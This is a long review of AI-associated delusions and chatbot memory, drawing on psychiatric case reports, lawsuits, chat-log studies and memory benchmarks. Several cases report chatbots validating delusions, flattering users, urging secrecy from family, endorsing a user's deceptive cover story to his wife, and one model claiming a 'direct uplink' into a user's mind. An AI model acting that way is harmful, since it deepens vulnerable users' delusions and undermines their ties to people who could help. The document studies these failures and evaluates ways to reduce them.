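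In 2012 Gold and Gold described five patients who believed their lives were being filmed and broadcast. They mentioned *The Truman Show*, a 1998 film in which this happens to the hero. The review also describes a later case of an adolescent who developed a similar delusion after long hours of online lessons in front of a webcam.

Recommendation feeds complicate ideas of reference because software now chooses posts and songs to suit each user. A patient may report coded messages in Instagram posts or a Spotify playlist. The playlist really was chosen for the patient, though no one has hidden a message in it. A user whose recommendations have adjusted to her low mood may also see more posts that seem to be about how she feels.

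The largest recent group in the review was 228 adults with psychosis treated at an outpatient program between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 with delusions, 104 (52%) had delusions involving technology. The odds of such delusions rose by about 15% a year, which would triple them over eight years, but the margin of error runs from almost no change to nearly a ninefold increase. The most common beliefs were about surveillance and hacking, so the figure of 104 is weak evidence about messages in particular. All the patients also came from a single center.

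### An old disorder, or a medium that answers

This history supports a skeptical reading, in which AI supplies new content for an old disorder. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes the phenomenon as "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology". On this reading, a man who finds messages in ChatGPT's answers today would have heard them on the radio in 1950, and without ChatGPT he would find them somewhere else.

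This reading is hard to test because almost any evidence fits it. Patients who mention chatbots can be described as having the old disorder with new content, and those who still mention television as having it with the old content. The 2026 review acknowledges this circularity and suggests that researchers should predict in advance which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies. A shift in content also wouldn't show whether more people were becoming ill. If radio had caused a few extra cases in the 1930s, hospital records of what patients talked about would look much the same.

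Even the skeptics accept that a chatbot differs from a radio because it converses. If a user asks an assistant whether it is sending him signals, it may say yes, or it may say no and suggest that he talk to someone. Interactivity could therefore harm some users and protect others.

Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, list what they consider new: responses to everything the user writes, a tone that mirrors the user's mood, and availability at all hours. They describe an assistant as a possible source of stress for people who are already vulnerable, but don't propose a new diagnosis or claim that chatbots cause psychosis. If they are right, harm should rise with hours of use, and rise faster among people who sleep badly or have schizotypal traits, which can be tested.

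A little evidence links chatbot use to psychosis risk. The 2026 review cites a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at higher risk of psychosis were more likely to use generative AI intensively, to treat a chatbot as a friend, therapist or partner, and to report delusion-related content in their chats. But participants answered only once, so the survey can't show whether chatbots make people worse or people who are already troubled turn to chatbots.

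Neither side says much about memory, but memory strengthens the reply to the skeptics. A radio host speaks to everyone, so a friend can point out that thousands of others heard the same words. But only the user received the assistant's answer, and some of it may actually have depended on facts about them. Hirjak and Fuchs, whom the review cites, argue that modern technology suits psychotic experience so well partly because its workings are hidden. A stored profile that the user has never read is a good example of this.

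### How often chance produces a match

Some answers will fit a user's life by accident. If each stored fact has a 1% chance of matching something in an answer, and the matches are independent, the chance of at least one match among *n* facts is

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This probability is about 10% with 10 facts and 87% with 200. The last column of the table shows how little evidence a match provides. It gives 1/P, the largest factor by which a match can multiply the odds that the answer contains a deliberate message. This upper limit assumes that such a message would always produce a match.

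| Facts | Chance of at least one match | Average number of matches | Most a match can multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 87% | 2.0 | 1.2 |

A user who has only a handful of facts in mind may think a match is strong evidence, but if 200 facts could have matched, it is almost no evidence. Repeated use has the same effect, since 10 facts and 20 answers also give 200 chances for a match. Facts such as a wedding, a husband and a house move tend to come up together, so matches would cluster. Fewer answers would contain a match than if the facts were independent, but some would contain several, and those would be the most unsettling.

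Coincidental matches between an assistant's replies and a user's life would be just as common with the memory feature turned off, because the user notices them by connecting the replies to the thousands of facts she knows about herself. Memory adds matches that come from stored facts. Once an assistant has correctly mentioned her sister and her north-facing kitchen, she has good reason to think that it uses facts about her life, and a coincidental match becomes harder to dismiss.

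### Whether Barnum statements lead to ideas of reference

The classic Barnum experiments don't show that being told "You are often critical of yourself" makes people more likely to find messages in songs or headlines. Forer and his successors asked readers how accurate or personal a description seemed, but did not measure ideas of reference before and after. Accounts of cold reading describe clients who are amazed by the psychic, but don't report that they later hear messages meant for them on the radio. For now, this link is an inference, and evidence for it would make the comparison with psychics much stronger.

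The comparison with Forer's study is also open to doubt. His students thought the sketch was about them because he had told them so and typed their names on it, whereas someone with an idea of reference concludes that something is about them without being told.

The same people may still be prone to both accepting Barnum statements and having ideas of reference. In the investment-game experiment by Lee and colleagues, participants who believed in the paranormal found invented AI predictions more valid. Lenzenweger's team found a correlation of 0.61 between magical thinking and scores on the Referential Thinking Scale. A person given to magical thinking could therefore be impressed by a Barnum statement and also find messages in newspapers, without the statement causing them to find those messages. To separate these explanations, researchers could give half of a group a Barnum sketch and the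 other half a dull text, then use the interview scale with everyone a week later.

### How conversation can entrench a belief

An idea of reference does little harm if it fades. *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia* describes one way it may persist. French psychiatrists in 1909 used the term "delusional misinterpretation" for a process in which a person gives a personal meaning to something real and gradually becomes convinced of it through reflection. Some people now do this reflecting in conversation with an AI assistant.

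In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025), a philosopher at the University of Exeter, argues that a chatbot can become part of a person's thinking. She starts from a well-known thought experiment about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory. In her version, Otto relies on a chatbot that remembers his past conversations. If it adds an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" to his favorite places in New York, he may seem to remember the museum rather than just read a false statement about it.

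Unlike a notebook, a chatbot also responds as a companion would. People check what is real with one another, as when someone who hears a ringing noise asks her partner whether he hears it too. Osler thinks that a chatbot can seem to provide the same confirmation, even to users who know it isn't a person, and that this makes a private belief feel shared. Her main example is a man whose companion chatbot approved of his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

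The partner's answer is useful because he can listen for himself, whereas a chatbot usually has only the user's account. In an exchange Osler imagines, she asks Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, and Claude accepts that the vault exists and suggests a lawyer. A stored profile could make this worse. If a user writes in March that her colleagues are leaving hints for her and the assistant mentions the hints in June, it may seem to be confirming them independently.

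Osler's argument is philosophical and includes no experiment. She also uses "delusion" broadly enough to cover a person who gets a chatbot to agree that he was the reasonable one in a family argument. She explains how a belief might harden once someone has it, but says much less about where an idea of reference comes from.

Dohnány and colleagues propose a more measurable version. In their account, a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot, trained on human approval, agrees. The user becomes more confident and writes something more suspicious, which the chatbot then builds on. The researchers compare this loop to *folie à deux*, in which two people share and reinforce a delusion.

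Researchers tested the idea by simulating 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot. Each began with the user saying that colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch and asking whether it was deliberate. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were, and each chatbot had one of six characters, from one that encouraged paranoia to one that asked questions. After ten turns, another copy of the model rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

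Each side influenced the other. A more paranoid message from the user predicted a more paranoid reply (a coefficient of 0.450), and a more paranoid reply predicted a more paranoid next message from the user (0.374). If these are points on the same scale, an extra point of paranoia in the user adds 0.45 points to the reply and returns to the user as 0.45 × 0.374, or about 0.17 points. That echo alone would soon die away. Whether paranoia keeps growing depends on how much of it each side also carries over from its own previous message. If both carry over a share *a*, the loop grows only when

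(1 − a)² < 0.450 × 0.374,

which means that *a* has to be more than about 0.59. A user who mostly drops a worry between messages would calm down, while one who broods on it would not.

The simulation is weak evidence about people. The same language model played the human and did the rating. The researchers told some of the chatbots to be paranoid, as a stand-in for what a long relationship might produce. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking, and call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

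The simulations also didn't include a memory feature, though the model suggests what one might do. Without memory, a new chat resets the chatbot's side of the loop, and a user who still feels slighted about the lunch has to persuade it from the beginning. A memory feature can instead start the new chat with a note that her colleagues exclude her. If the software takes notes as Mem0 did, there will be no record that the assistant had doubted this.

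## Clinical cases and chat logs

In 2025 a Danish man in his twenties uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Parts of the answer resonated with him, and he later told a newspaper, "It felt as though it knew me." Three months after the upload he was on a closed psychiatric ward, convinced that politicians were calling on him through the news. His psychiatrists described the case in August 2026. Of the detailed cases so far, it comes closest to showing the full path from sharing personal facts with a chatbot to having delusions of reference.

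### The man with the diary

The man had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. After the assessment he wrote to it far more often, and over about four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement dating back to the beginning of the universe. He and ChatGPT called the movement "the Herd". He thought it could predict the stock markets and so protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT called his ideas groundbreaking, connected them with real-world events, and urged him to keep them from people who didn't understand him.

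His family first noticed a change eight weeks before his admission, on a trip where he was elated and unusually talkative. A few days before the admission, he sensed that something major was about to happen on the stock market, and he spent two days roaming the grounds of the national parliament until the security service asked him to leave. He contacted several prominent politicians on the day his family brought him to hospital. This is very close to another example Østergaard invented for his 2023 editorial, in which someone stays up all night with a chatbot, works out how to save the planet and emails Al Gore. Østergaard also co-wrote the case report, so he had some stake in seeing his editorial confirmed.

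The man clearly had delusions of reference, but he read hidden messages into media coverage. The published description doesn't suggest that he also read them into ChatGPT's text.

Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. He took no drugs, and he had friends and a happy relationship. But he had a master's thesis to finish, a close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. His family thought he was sleeping less, but his smartwatch showed about eight hours a night. His psychiatrists settled on a final diagnosis of a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms only after reading the ChatGPT log, months after his discharge.

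The psychiatrists concede that they can't know what would have happened without ChatGPT, yet they fully agree with the patient, who is sure he would not have become ill. One case can't support that much confidence, especially since a first manic episode often comes in early adulthood anyway. The patient also came forward after reading a newspaper article about delusions and chatbots, which may have influenced his memories. But he had mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department long before he read the article, and nobody there followed up.

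ChatGPT's agreement was evidently not enough by itself to keep his delusions going. He kept writing to ChatGPT on the ward, and it kept confirming his beliefs. He later admitted that he was still psychotic when he left the ward and had known what to say to get out. Yet three weeks after his discharge he had no delusions, even though he never took the antipsychotic drug his doctors had prescribed.

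The diary is the best reason to connect this case with personalization. It gave ChatGPT far more information than Forer's students gave him, and the man felt known before the delusions began. But he had knowingly supplied the facts himself, all at once, so he could be impressed without being mistaken about their source. ChatGPT can also use an uploaded diary with the memory feature switched off, because the text goes straight into the conversation. His psychiatrists did not isolate the effect of the memory feature, so we can't tell whether details from the diary came back in later chats because ChatGPT had stored them.

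His remark also doesn't show how good the assessment was. With 200 pages of diary, a model could plausibly write something perceptive, or it could just add names and dates to a few Barnum statements. Someone with both the diary and the answer could check which it did.

### A woman who thought ChatGPT was testing her

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional whose brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. While very short of sleep after being on call, she started using ChatGPT and asked whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She stayed up another night, giving it more details about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy".

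ChatGPT warned a woman that it could never replace her brother. It also produced a long list of his "digital footprints" and told her that tools for digital resurrection were emerging. "You're not crazy," it wrote, and added that a door was waiting for her to knock "in the right rhythm". A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

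She had more risk factors than the Danish man: diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, a prescription stimulant, and a self-described tendency toward magical thinking, which is associated with higher scores on the Referential Thinking Scale. Her firm understanding of how language models work did not protect her.

Her belief that ChatGPT was testing her comes close to a delusion of reference about an assistant's own text, since it implies a hidden purpose aimed at her. Pierre and colleagues don't classify it that way, but they contrast the case with ideas of reference about television or radio, where the set is only a passive object. They argue from the logs that ChatGPT helped the delusions form.

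Memory could have played only a small part in her first episode. She had only just begun to use the chatbot, so any stored profile was a day or two old, and she had typed in the details about her brother during those same nights. The list of "digital footprints" matters more, because if it contained true facts that she had not supplied, she could easily have taken it as a sign in her grief. But those facts would have come from the public web rather than from the chatbot's memory.

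Three months later she became ill again after stopping the antipsychotic, restarting the stimulant and losing sleep while flying. This time she also believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She had named it Alfred and talked with it at length about a man she liked, so it may have stored much more about her than before. But the newer model, GPT-5, struck her as "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues found that these delusions arose largely without its encouragement, which suggests that her illness could produce such beliefs with little help from an assistant.

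### A transcript from a drug-induced episode

A British case shows how an assistant can use personal facts to claim authority. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights and talked intensely with ChatGPT, he said, to make sense of the drug experience. He came to believe that his brain had become perfect and that scientists should study its link with AI.

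He gave his doctors the full transcript of one long chat. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT replied that he had finished "Level 1 of Enlightenment". He also asked whether its answers were correct, and it replied that they were "correct for your situation, based on what you've told me". This comes close to the third link in the claim, because ChatGPT used what the man had told it as a reason for him to trust its judgment. He refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department and said that advice from the chatbot had influenced him.

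Alongside the flattery in the transcript, ChatGPT advised him to get enough sleep, not to quit his job without a plan, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts.

His delusions were grandiose, and Shah and Morrin don't report any ideas of reference. They consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. He had also had gambling debts, stress at work and a bereavement. He never asked ChatGPT to be so supportive in this transcript, but Shah and Morrin point out that he might have done so in another chat they couldn't see. A memory feature could have carried such a request into this conversation, though there is no evidence that it did.

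### James and other users in the press

None of the three hospital cases shows the memory feature at work. The best example is still James, the technology worker who took ChatGPT's recall of old chats as evidence of a mind. According to Gold, he took a low dose of an antidepressant and had no history of psychosis. He began thought experiments about the nature of AI in May 2025, and by June he was trying to free a "digital God". In the log, ChatGPT guides him through building its new home. It also approves ("It buys us time") of the cover story he told his wife, that he was making a device like Amazon's Alexa.

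James correctly believed that ChatGPT knew about the old chats but misunderstood how, which is the mistake that the comparison with hot reading predicts. The recall surprised him around June, which fits OpenAI's extension of the upgrade to free accounts on 3 June, although Gold doesn't mention which kind of account he had. However, James's delusion was not referential, as far as Gold reports.

Other users reached similar convictions with no obvious help from memory. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, recalls asking ChatGPT about the number pi in May 2025. Within weeks he believed that he had invented a form of mathematics that could break encryption and had uncovered a message from aliens. He had used ChatGPT for everyday questions for a couple of years, but its praise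 for his ideas about numbers drew him in. He stopped believing the claims after he took them to Google's Gemini. Gemini didn't have his ChatGPT history, but it was also a different model, so his case doesn't show what ChatGPT would have done without that history.

Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur in Ohio, blames ChatGPT's memory feature. CBS News reports that he turned to ChatGPT for parenting advice and ended up discussing his childhood trauma, and that it told him he was teaching it empathy and had discovered a new way to train AI. He had grown up in an abusive religious community. As he used the chatbot more, its answers took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth, he told Harrison Dupré. "I gave it so much context to grab from," he said. His account is good evidence that personal facts shaped the answers, but weaker evidence that the memory feature was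 responsible, because a long enough conversation would have contained the same facts.

OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reports that ChatGPT told a writer named Small that she had known her soulmate in 87 previous lives and that they had owned a feminist bookstore together in 1949. People assume she had brought up past lives first, but she insists she hadn't. If she's right, the most personal things ChatGPT told her weren't based on any stored fact. Past lives are a convenient subject for invention because she couldn't check the claims against anything she knew.

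### Dating the crises to April 2025

Harrison Dupré describes two men whose wives had both come to believe in a spiritual world inside ChatGPT. When the men compared notes by phone, they realized that both marriages had started to break down after the memory upgrade of 10 April 2025. One of them said the date "aligns perfectly".

Such matches are easier to find than one might expect. If crises began evenly through the year, about one in six would begin in the two months after any given date, and the chance of this being true for both families in a given pair would be about 1 in 36. But 100 families make 4,950 possible pairs, and about 138 of them would match by chance. The Human Line, a support group that Brooks helped to found, has around 200 members. People also find it hard to say when a gradual change began, and may choose a well-known date as the start.

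Even a real cluster after 10 April would have several possible causes. OpenAI released its extremely flattering version of GPT-4o later that month. ChatGPT was gaining users, so even a constant rate of illness among them would have produced more cases. The first prominent press reports, in May and June, gave families a name for what they were seeing. Nicholls and colleagues (no connection to Chad Nicholls) write that delusions linked to GPT-4o were rarely reported in its first year but often reported after updates had made it more sycophantic. They find the timing suggestive but don't know whether cases increased or people paid more attention.

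Some evidence favors memory over flattery as the explanation for these spirals. OpenAI withdrew the extremely flattering version of GPT-4o within about a week but kept the memory upgrade. Brooks and James both began their spirals in May, so the withdrawn version can't have produced most of what they read. However, the ordinary GPT-4o that replaced it was still fairly agreeable.

Other cases started too early for the upgrade to have caused them. The users who told Altman about ChatGPT's unique understanding of them emailed him in March. OPB dates Small's story to early April, which must be April 2025 or earlier because the article is from February 2026. She was probably hearing about her past lives before the upgrade. The theory might still fit these users if they had an earlier partial release of the feature, which one account places in February, but it is hard to refute if its starting date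 can be moved.

OpenAI could do much better with its own records, because paying users got the upgrade in April and free users did not get it until June. Both groups used GPT-4o. Suppose that between these dates the number of new crises per million users rose from 10 to 20 a month among paying users and from 5 to 8 among free ones. The free users' increase of 3 would reflect flattery, publicity and everything else that affected both groups. This would leave

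(20 − 10) − (8 − 5) = 7

crises per million for the memory upgrade to explain. These numbers are invented, and the calculation has a weakness. Paying users probably spend more time with ChatGPT, so the same flattery could have harmed them more. A comparison of people with similar hours of use would reduce that problem.

### What the lawsuits allege

More than 20 individual lawsuits allege that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, physical harm or death, and several mention memory. Austin Gordon, who lived in Colorado, died by suicide at the age of 40. His family argues that GPT-4o "stored and referenced user information across conversations in order to create deeper intimacy". Their complaint lists memory, along with sycophancy and humanlike behavior, as features that made GPT-4o a "far more dangerous product". Harrison Dupré reports that logs of Gordon's last conversation show ChatGPT referring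 to earlier conversations about his childhood and interests.

If the logs are as she describes, the assistant used personal details from past chats in its answers at a moment when doing so could cause great harm. The family also alleges that OpenAI designed the feature to create intimacy and that this contributed to Gordon's death. That allegation concerns attachment and suicide, and nothing in her account suggests that he had delusions of reference.

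Brooks sued in November 2025 as part of a group of seven cases, which OpenAI called "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". In response to the lawsuits generally, the company has retired GPT-4o, defended its safety work and maintained that its newer models are less sycophantic. These responses address flattery but mostly not the complaint about memory.

### Chat logs from 19 users

Reporters and lawyers choose which parts of a log to quote. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this selection by analyzing all 391,562 messages they collected from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The team, based mainly at Stanford, drew up 28 categories of behavior and had a Gemini model label every message.

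The model flagged delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. It flagged 21.2% of the chatbots' messages for claiming or hinting that the chatbot was sentient, 37.5% for giving the user or the user's ideas some grand significance, and 36.3% for restating what the user had written. A message could fall into several categories. Psychics also use the technique of repeating a client's own words, and a chatbot can do this without a memory feature because the user's words are in the same conversation.

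Few of the users' beliefs were clearly referential. Nine of the 19 developed pseudoscientific theories, and nine discussed AI sentience at length. Three felt that someone was watching them, including one who wrote, "There are others watching, aren't there". The researchers had no category for hidden messages, so they may have overlooked some. But they also read the transcripts themselves and summarized what had gone wrong for each user, and hidden messages weren't among the recurring themes.

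Users worried that "their" chatbot would disappear between sessions, so they devised rituals and coded messages to preserve it and to check that it was still the same one. One user had the chatbot write a mystical description of its own personality, then pasted it into many conversations. A better memory feature would have spared these users the work of maintaining continuity themselves, and perhaps also removed an occasional reminder that no one is there when a new chat starts.

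The logs can't show how much the feature contributed. ChatGPT's export files include hidden entries that the user never sees but that can influence a reply, and the researchers left these out. If the files contained any stored facts supplied by the software, these were probably among the hidden entries.

The sample has other limits:

- The researchers recruited people who believed that a chatbot had harmed them, many through the Human Line, and dropped logs that showed no sign of delusions. The study therefore can't show how often delusions occur or what sets these users apart.
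- One user supplied 31% of the messages, and three supplied 57%.
- The labels are rough. In a random check of 280 items, the model marked 49 as showing the behavior in question, while a majority of human raters marked 25. Common behaviors may be considerably rarer than the percentages suggest.

About 81% of the chats with a known model were with GPT-4o. Eleven of the logs are dated and cover periods of roughly one to three years, so they could support a before-and-after comparison around 10 April 2025. The test would be small, and GPT-4o's flattery would still confound it, but it would rely on what people wrote at the time rather than on what they remember.

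### Replaying the conversations

In *DelusionEval*, the same group later turned these logs into a test for other models (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). They took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each from the chats of 18 users. They gave a model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and then returned to the original transcript for the next step. Another model judged whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviors.

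GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, so the researchers could compare its new replies with its original ones. The table shows the percentage of replies with each behavior. It includes GPT-5.4, a later model that OpenAI has since replaced.

| Behavior | Original chats | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2 | 50.3 | 15.6 |
| Romantic or personal bond | 67.0 | 36.0 | 11.1 |
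| Sycophancy | 62.2 | 35.5 | about 21 |
| Helping with harm | 11.7 | 6.7 | under 1 |

GPT-4o behaved much better in the replay than in the original chats. Moore and colleagues list the missing memory feature as one possible reason, along with missing system prompts, other missing context and different model versions. If memory accounted for even half of the gap in delusional content, its effect would be very large.

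The researchers also give a more mundane explanation, which is that they picked these stretches because the chatbot had behaved badly in them. If someone flips 100 coins, keeps the 50 or so that land heads, and flips those again, only about 25 will land heads the second time, although the coins haven't changed. A model whose replies vary between attempts will likewise do better when researchers replay its worst moments, and this could account for the entire gap. At least a quarter of the original replies also came from models that the researchers couldn't identify, so the replays didn't always compare GPT-4o with itself.

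Researchers could easily find out more by replaying each stretch of chat twice, once with a profile drawn from the user's earlier chats and once without. Selection would affect both versions equally, so any difference would come from the profile.

In a related test, Moore and colleagues put more of the original conversation before the stretch. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and expressions of a personal bond by about 6. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The model's behavior worsened in these ways even though sycophancy did not clearly change. It is unknown whether a half-page summary of the earlier conversation would have the same effect.

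### One history, five models

Nicholls and colleagues found in an experiment published in April 2026 that more history doesn't always make a model worse. One of the researchers had a long conversation with GPT-5 as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes certain that the world is a computer simulation. The team then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116 (about 30,000 tokens), followed by one of 16 worrying messages. In one, Lee wanted to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he thought the chatbot was putting thoughts into his head.

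Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and protective behavior, without knowing which model had written it.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of more history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.47 |
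| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns |

The message about inserted thoughts is the closest to a referential belief about an assistant. Without any history, Gemini denied sending Lee anything. With the full history, it answered, "I can confirm it", and described "a direct uplink" between them. A user who already suspects a private channel would likely take that reply as very strong evidence of one.

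GPT-5.2 used the same history to challenge the delusion. It reminded Lee that he had called it the only part of reality he was still certain of, and told him this was a warning sign. Remembered facts can evidently help an assistant detect that someone is getting worse, which is a serious argument for memory. But a stored profile might not preserve the right facts. A note that reads "User is interested in simulation theory" gives much less reason for concern than 50 turns of Lee's own words.

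Praise did not correlate with the risky behaviors, and several of the most harmful replies contained no praise. They took the simulation for granted and continued from there.

The experiment used one invented conversation and, with a few exceptions, one reply from each model to each message. The conversation got stranger as it got longer, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of content. The GPT-4o tested was the original May 2024 version, without the later changes that made the model more flattering. No one in distress read the replies, so the scores measure only what the models wrote, not how it would have affected Lee.

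### Health records and the missing denominator

None of these studies can show how common the problem is. In Denmark, Olsen and two colleagues searched the notes of a large psychiatric service and, according to Moore and colleagues, found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Searching records avoids some of the bias in cases drawn from support groups and newspapers, because the patients did not have to come forward. But everyone in these records was already a patient, and many were probably ill before they used a chatbot.

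The search could also find only what clinicians had written down. The Danish man with the diary told the emergency department that some of his ideas had developed with ChatGPT, but his doctors learned the extent of this only because he contacted a journalist half a year later. The number of patients whose delusions involved chatbots could therefore be far higher than 38, though the number whom chatbots made worse could be lower.

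Other figures have similar problems. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, told CNN in 2025 that he had admitted 12 patients whose psychosis had worsened partly through talking to chatbots, but he had no comparable group who hadn't used one. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 560,000 of 800 million people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have had these symptoms anyway, since delusional beliefs are not especially rare in the general population, as Nicholls and colleagues note.

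To draw any conclusion about memory from the 0.07%, OpenAI would have to split it by whether users had the feature switched on. Even then, the two groups may differ. People who fear being watched have an obvious reason to switch memory off, and that alone could make it look safer than it is.

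## Design changes that could lower the risk

Companies don't need to know how common these delusions are before they change their products, but every safeguard has drawbacks. Switching memory off for everyone would stop an assistant from bringing up a user's divorce in a chat about houseplants, but it would also make the assistant forget another user's nut allergy when suggesting a cake recipe. Researchers have tested several less drastic changes. Their tests measure what models write, so they can show that a change makes answers less intrusive or less agreeable, but not that it prevents referential beliefs.

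### Relevance checks

Pulipaka and colleagues tried two ways of withholding irrelevant facts from the model. In one, software compared each stored fact's embedding with the question's and held back any fact that wasn't similar enough. In the other, a separate language model chose which facts to pass on. The table shows average failure rates on PersistBench.

| Check | Used an irrelevant fact (%) | Sycophancy (%) | Missed a useful fact (%) |
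|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum similarity | 50 | 88 | 20 |
| Similarity of at least 60% | 0 | 14 | 97 |
| A model chooses the facts | 31 (from 50) | almost unchanged | 27 (from 19) |

The strict similarity check did very well in every column except the last. It withheld so much that the assistant failed 97% of the questions that needed a stored fact, which is hardly better than having no memory. Letting the model choose which memories to use led to more sensible choices but barely reduced sycophancy, probably because the beliefs that cause sycophancy are often relevant to the question. For example, a man's conviction that he can predict the stock market is relevant when he asks about shares.

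A simpler option is to give the model all the facts and instruct it to be careful with them. Pulipaka and colleagues compared several such instructions on five models. Telling a model to ignore memories unless they were "strictly necessary to answer correctly" reduced the failures but also suppressed useful personalization. An automatic method that repeatedly rewrote the instructions based on examples of failures achieved the best balance. Its final instructions were to sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant ones, and never to treat the user's opinions as fact. These worked better than instructions Claude Opus 4.5 wrote with access to the grading rules. But the method used 20 examples of each kind of question in PersistBench, so it may work less well on other questions.

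Hu and colleagues tested five fixes that act after the software fetches memories and before the model answers. Three prompt the model to judge whether each memory is relevant, and two condense the memories to make them more focused. With GPT-4o-mini, the most effective fixes raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0%, but they often lowered scores on a separate recall test, by up to 8.5%. The gentler fixes left recall intact but raised OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%. GPT-4o-mini's best score with memory was about 56, so even a 20% improvement would bring it only to about 67, compared with 83 without memory.

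### Separate memories and expiry dates

A product could also keep separate memories for separate purposes, so that nothing from a chat about a marriage reaches a chat about work. This would prevent many of the failures in PersistBench. In the worst combination of topics, facts about education and formative experiences turned up in answers about health on 61% of the relevant questions. But strict separation would also have stopped ChatGPT from using an OpenAI employee's old lab results when she asked about vaccinations for a trip. An assistant could instead ask before using a fact from another part of the user's life, though the user would then have an extra question to answer.

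Expiry dates on memories would have helped Del Rosario, whose divorce kept coming up months after he had planned his holiday. They suit plans and moods better than allergies, so each kind of fact would need its own lifetime. ChatGPT's newer system already rewrites a planned trip as a past one, but a past trip can still come up in answers where it doesn't belong. None of the three benchmarks varied the age of a memory, so the benefit of expiry is unmeasured.

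### Leaving beliefs out, or recording the objection

Remembering facts such as "has two children" causes less trouble than remembering beliefs such as "has discovered a new form of mathematics". Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the most effective protection is to keep problematic memories from being stored or reused indiscriminately. They found average sycophancy of about 89% or higher in every subject they tested, from health to culture, so excluding sensitive subjects wouldn't be enough. A better rule would exclude unverified claims about the world and grand descriptions of the user, whatever the subject.

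Software may struggle to apply such a rule. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict whether a memory would make a model abandon a right answer. Most scored below 70% on a standard measure where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction scores 100%. Some unverified claims are also useful. A nurse will want an assistant to explain a drug differently than it would to a patient, even though it can't check that she is a nurse.

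The alternative is to keep the belief and store the assistant's objection beside it. Bensal and colleagues tested three changes to Mem0, the note-taking system that had kept users' mistakes and lost the corrections. One added a caution that memories might be opinions or misconceptions. Another made Mem0 take notes on the assistant's messages as well as the user's. The third replaced the notes with a prose summary of the whole conversation, about as short as a memory system's usual notes. The table shows how often the model then abandoned a right answer for the user's wrong one, and how well it did on a multiple-choice recall test.

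| Change to Mem0 | Moral questions (%) | Science and medicine (%) | Recall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| Caution about the memories | 26.5 | 2.4 | 72.6 |
| Assistant's messages included | 20.3 | 2.2 | 75.2 |
| Summary instead of notes | 12.8 | 1.3 | 75.7 |

The summary cut failures on moral questions by more than two-thirds without hurting recall, which improved slightly. The model did better still with the full conversation, so the summary lost some useful information. Bensal and colleagues don't recommend the method as a finished product because they built no way to update old summaries, which would begin to contradict one another. On OP-Bench, memory systems that wrote summaries brought up irrelevant facts more often than systems that searched old chats. A company that adopted summaries to reduce sycophancy might therefore need a stronger relevance check.

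When the researchers included the assistant's messages, they labeled every message as the user's, so Mem0 often recorded the mistake and its correction as one confused opinion. For the user who thinks her colleagues are leaving hints, that might produce "User believes colleagues are leaving hints and that there is no evidence of this." A better note would keep the speakers apart: "On 4 March the user said that colleagues were leaving hints. The assistant saw no evidence of it." If the subject came up in June, the note would give the model its earlier assessment as well as the user's claim. Bensal and colleagues consider this kind of note more promising but did not test it.

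### Showing where a detail came from

A label such as "from your chat on 12 May" might have kept James from taking ChatGPT's recall as evidence of a mind. ChatGPT's panel of sources partly does this, but it appears under the answer, where a startled user may not look. A label beside the recalled detail would be harder to miss.

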